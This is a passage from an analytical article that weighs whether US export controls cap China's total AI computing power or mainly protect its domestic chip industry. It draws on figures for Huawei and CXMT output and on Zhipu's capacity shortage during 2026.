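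*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, published by Epoch AI in November 2026, provides some of the best evidence for this side. It estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI found that China has plenty of electricity, but that Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia and that its best chips use more energy for the same work.

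At 7 percent each, about 14 Horingers would match Colossus 2. The comparison matters more for training than for serving, which can be spread over many smaller sites. The national total is a better measure of how many tokens China can serve.

Alderson sees the effect of the memory controls in Huawei's 950PR and 950DT, which are very similar processors with two different kinds of home-grown memory. He thinks Huawei made two versions because it can't get enough of the faster memory. That is an inference, since prefill needs less bandwidth and Huawei might have used slower memory for it anyway to save money. But the 950PR reads its memory at half the speed of the older 910C, which would be an odd choice if Huawei could get all the fast memory it wanted.

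Supporters of the protected-market reading can fairly reply that what people can do with the computing matters most, and that efficient models keep doing more with less of it. GLM-5.3-Flash beats the far larger GLM-5.2, which came out a couple of months earlier. If that pace continues, a fixed number of chips will serve better models to more people every year.

However, demand has been growing faster than efficiency. Zhipu's token volume rose more than fortyfold over the first half of 2026, while its cost per token fell by about 80 percent, so its total serving cost rose about eightfold.

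### How far 100,000 chips go

The market researcher IDC estimated that about four million AI chips were sold in China in 2025. Huawei supplied 812,000 of them, or about a fifth. Zhipu's fleet of 100,000 chips equals 2.5 percent of that year's sales.

SemiAnalysis forecast that in 2026 ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), the main Chinese maker of high-bandwidth memory, would produce enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 chips of the 910C's class. The rest would have to use foreign memory that Chinese buyers had stockpiled.

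The next table compares these totals with Zhipu's fleet. The last column converts them into equivalent numbers of Nvidia Rubin GPUs, based on 8-bit arithmetic speed and the generous assumption that every Chinese chip is a 910C.

| | Chips | Zhipu's 100,000 as a share | Equal to this many Rubin GPUs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhipu's fleet | 100,000 | | 9,000 |
| Chips that CXMT's memory allows in 2026 | 250,000 to 300,000 | 33 to 40 percent | 23,000 to 27,000 |
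| Huawei's planned 910C output in 2026 | 600,000 | 17 percent | 55,000 |
| All of Huawei's shipments in 2025 | 812,000 | 12 percent | 74,000 |

The Rubin equivalents are about 60 percent higher when measured by memory bandwidth, which matters more for generating text. Zhipu's whole fleet still equals fewer than 15,000 Rubin GPUs on that measure, or about 200 of Nvidia's 72-GPU racks.

The fleet is therefore large for China but small by US industry standards. A dozen companies with services of that size would need more AI chips than Huawei shipped last year, and supplying them with chips that use CXMT's memory would take at least four years at the 2026 production rate.

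At $30,000 each, one quarter's $2.4 billion in licensed Nvidia sales would pay for about 80,000 H200s. On paper, these match 100,000 910Cs in 8-bit arithmetic and read from memory about 20 percent faster. Those sales may therefore have added as much computing power to China as Zhipu's fleet has, but they have now stopped. To replace them, Chinese chipmakers would have to make about 400,000 more 910Cs a year.

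The memory figure is the strongest evidence that the export controls are a real constraint, but it is a forecast for one company and is counted in 910Cs, which have 128 gigabytes of memory each. The same supply of memory would be enough for twice as many 64-gigabyte chips, such as Huawei's older 910B. If Zhipu rented mostly chips of that size, its 100,000 chips used only about as much memory as 50,000 910Cs.

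Huawei's own memory for the 950 series may also add to the supply. No good public figure exists for how much of it Huawei can get, and this is probably the biggest gap in the evidence. Huawei's plan for up to 1.6 million dies in 2026 suggests a rough overall ceiling of 800,000 chips, if each contains two dies. That is about the number IDC reported for 2025, and the newer chips are slower than the 910C at 8-bit arithmetic. If the plan was accurate, Huawei's total output of computing power may hardly have grown this year.

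TrendForce's forecast seems to be better evidence for the protected-market reading. It expects domestic chips to take nearly 90 percent of China's high-end market in 2026. That would be a large shift, given that Huawei had a fifth of the market in 2025, but Huawei's share is of the overall market and doesn't include other Chinese companies.

Chinese companies' share of the market can rise even while China gets fewer new chips. For example, if they sell a million chips in each of two years while foreign sales fall from three million to 100,000, the domestic share rises from 25 to 91 percent, but the total falls by almost three quarters. These numbers are invented, but Nvidia's withdrawal in November pushes the real ones in the same direction. A 90 percent share would show that China depends much less on Nvidia for new chips. To show that China has enough of them, TrendForce would also need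 to report that total sales grew.

### Zhipu's own shortage

Zhipu ran out of computing power this year and then said it had enough, so its history is a small test of the two readings.

When Zhipu released GLM-5 in February, demand for its models rose to many times its earlier level, and the company used up nearly all its spare capacity within the week, 吕 reports. Zhipu stopped selling its Coding Plan, a subscription for programmers and one of its main products. With unlimited access to chips, it would have rented more of them instead of turning paying customers away.

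The company lifted the restrictions on 31 July, after raising the price, according to TechNode. In the same period it switched on more than 50,000 additional Chinese chips. On 11 September it finished raising $5 billion, and five days later management told investors that computing power was no longer the main limit on short-term revenue growth. It also raised its year-end target for recurring revenue from $2.4 billion to $3 billion, which suggests that management believed this.

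Zhipu went from turning customers away to having enough capacity in about half a year, and Chinese vendors supplied most of the known additions. This looks like a success for domestic supply, though several things besides new chips may have eased the shortage.

The price rise is one of them, because some customers leave when prices go up and the rest use less. GLM-5.3-Flash is another, since it does more with less hardware. The new money can't have helped yet, because five days is too short to install $5 billion worth of chips. Management was presumably talking about chips it expected to get.

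Foreign companies will also meet some of the demand for Zhipu's models. Zhipu told investors it had signed agreements with several large cloud companies in China and abroad, which will host its open models and start sharing revenue with it in October. The foreign ones probably run the models on Nvidia's chips, so part of Zhipu's growth may come from hardware that the US won't let it buy.

We also can't tell from Zhipu's relief whether China as a whole had enough chips. If the total supply is fixed, any chip Zhipu rents is unavailable to other companies. Its rival Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 17 July and had to stop taking new subscribers two days later to keep enough computing capacity for existing ones. At the time, Zhipu was about to add its 50,000 chips.

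One company's plans could take up a large share of the national limit. At management's price, Zhipu's $5 billion would buy the equivalent of about 140,000 910Cs, around half of the chips that CXMT's memory allows in a year, though Zhipu won't spend all of it on hardware.

### What would tell the two readings apart

Both sides can accept that Chinese chips serve capable models to a large number of users, that Nvidia's best chips are much faster, that Nvidia has lost most of its Chinese business, and that Chinese AI companies were short of computing power in the first half of 2026. The two readings are also partly compatible, because controls can create a protected chip industry and still limit China's total computing power for years while that industry grows. The disagreement is then about how long that limit lasts.

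The most useful number to watch is how many AI chips China makes with its own memory once the foreign stockpile is gone. If Chinese companies ship well over a million chips of the 910C's class in 2027 without foreign dies or memory, the controls will have failed to cap output, and the protected-market reading will look right. If that output stays near 300,000, the controls are limiting it, even if each chip serves GLM-5.3-Flash well. Counting chips by vendor isn't enough, because chips sold under a Chinese brand can contain imported parts.

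Prices would show the same thing sooner. Companies pay extra for smuggled or diverted Nvidia chips only if the domestic alternative is worse or they can't get enough of it. Udinmwen reports a markup of $2.8 million, presumably on a whole server or more, and says this markup explains why buyers take the risk. If domestic chips were plentiful and offered similar value for money, the markup should shrink toward zero.

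The February deadline for foreign data centres will also test domestic supply, because Chinese companies that lose rented Nvidia chips will all have to find capacity at home at about the same time. Supply is better than the memory forecast suggests if Zhipu and Moonshot keep selling subscriptions at stable prices through the spring, but not if they start turning customers away again.
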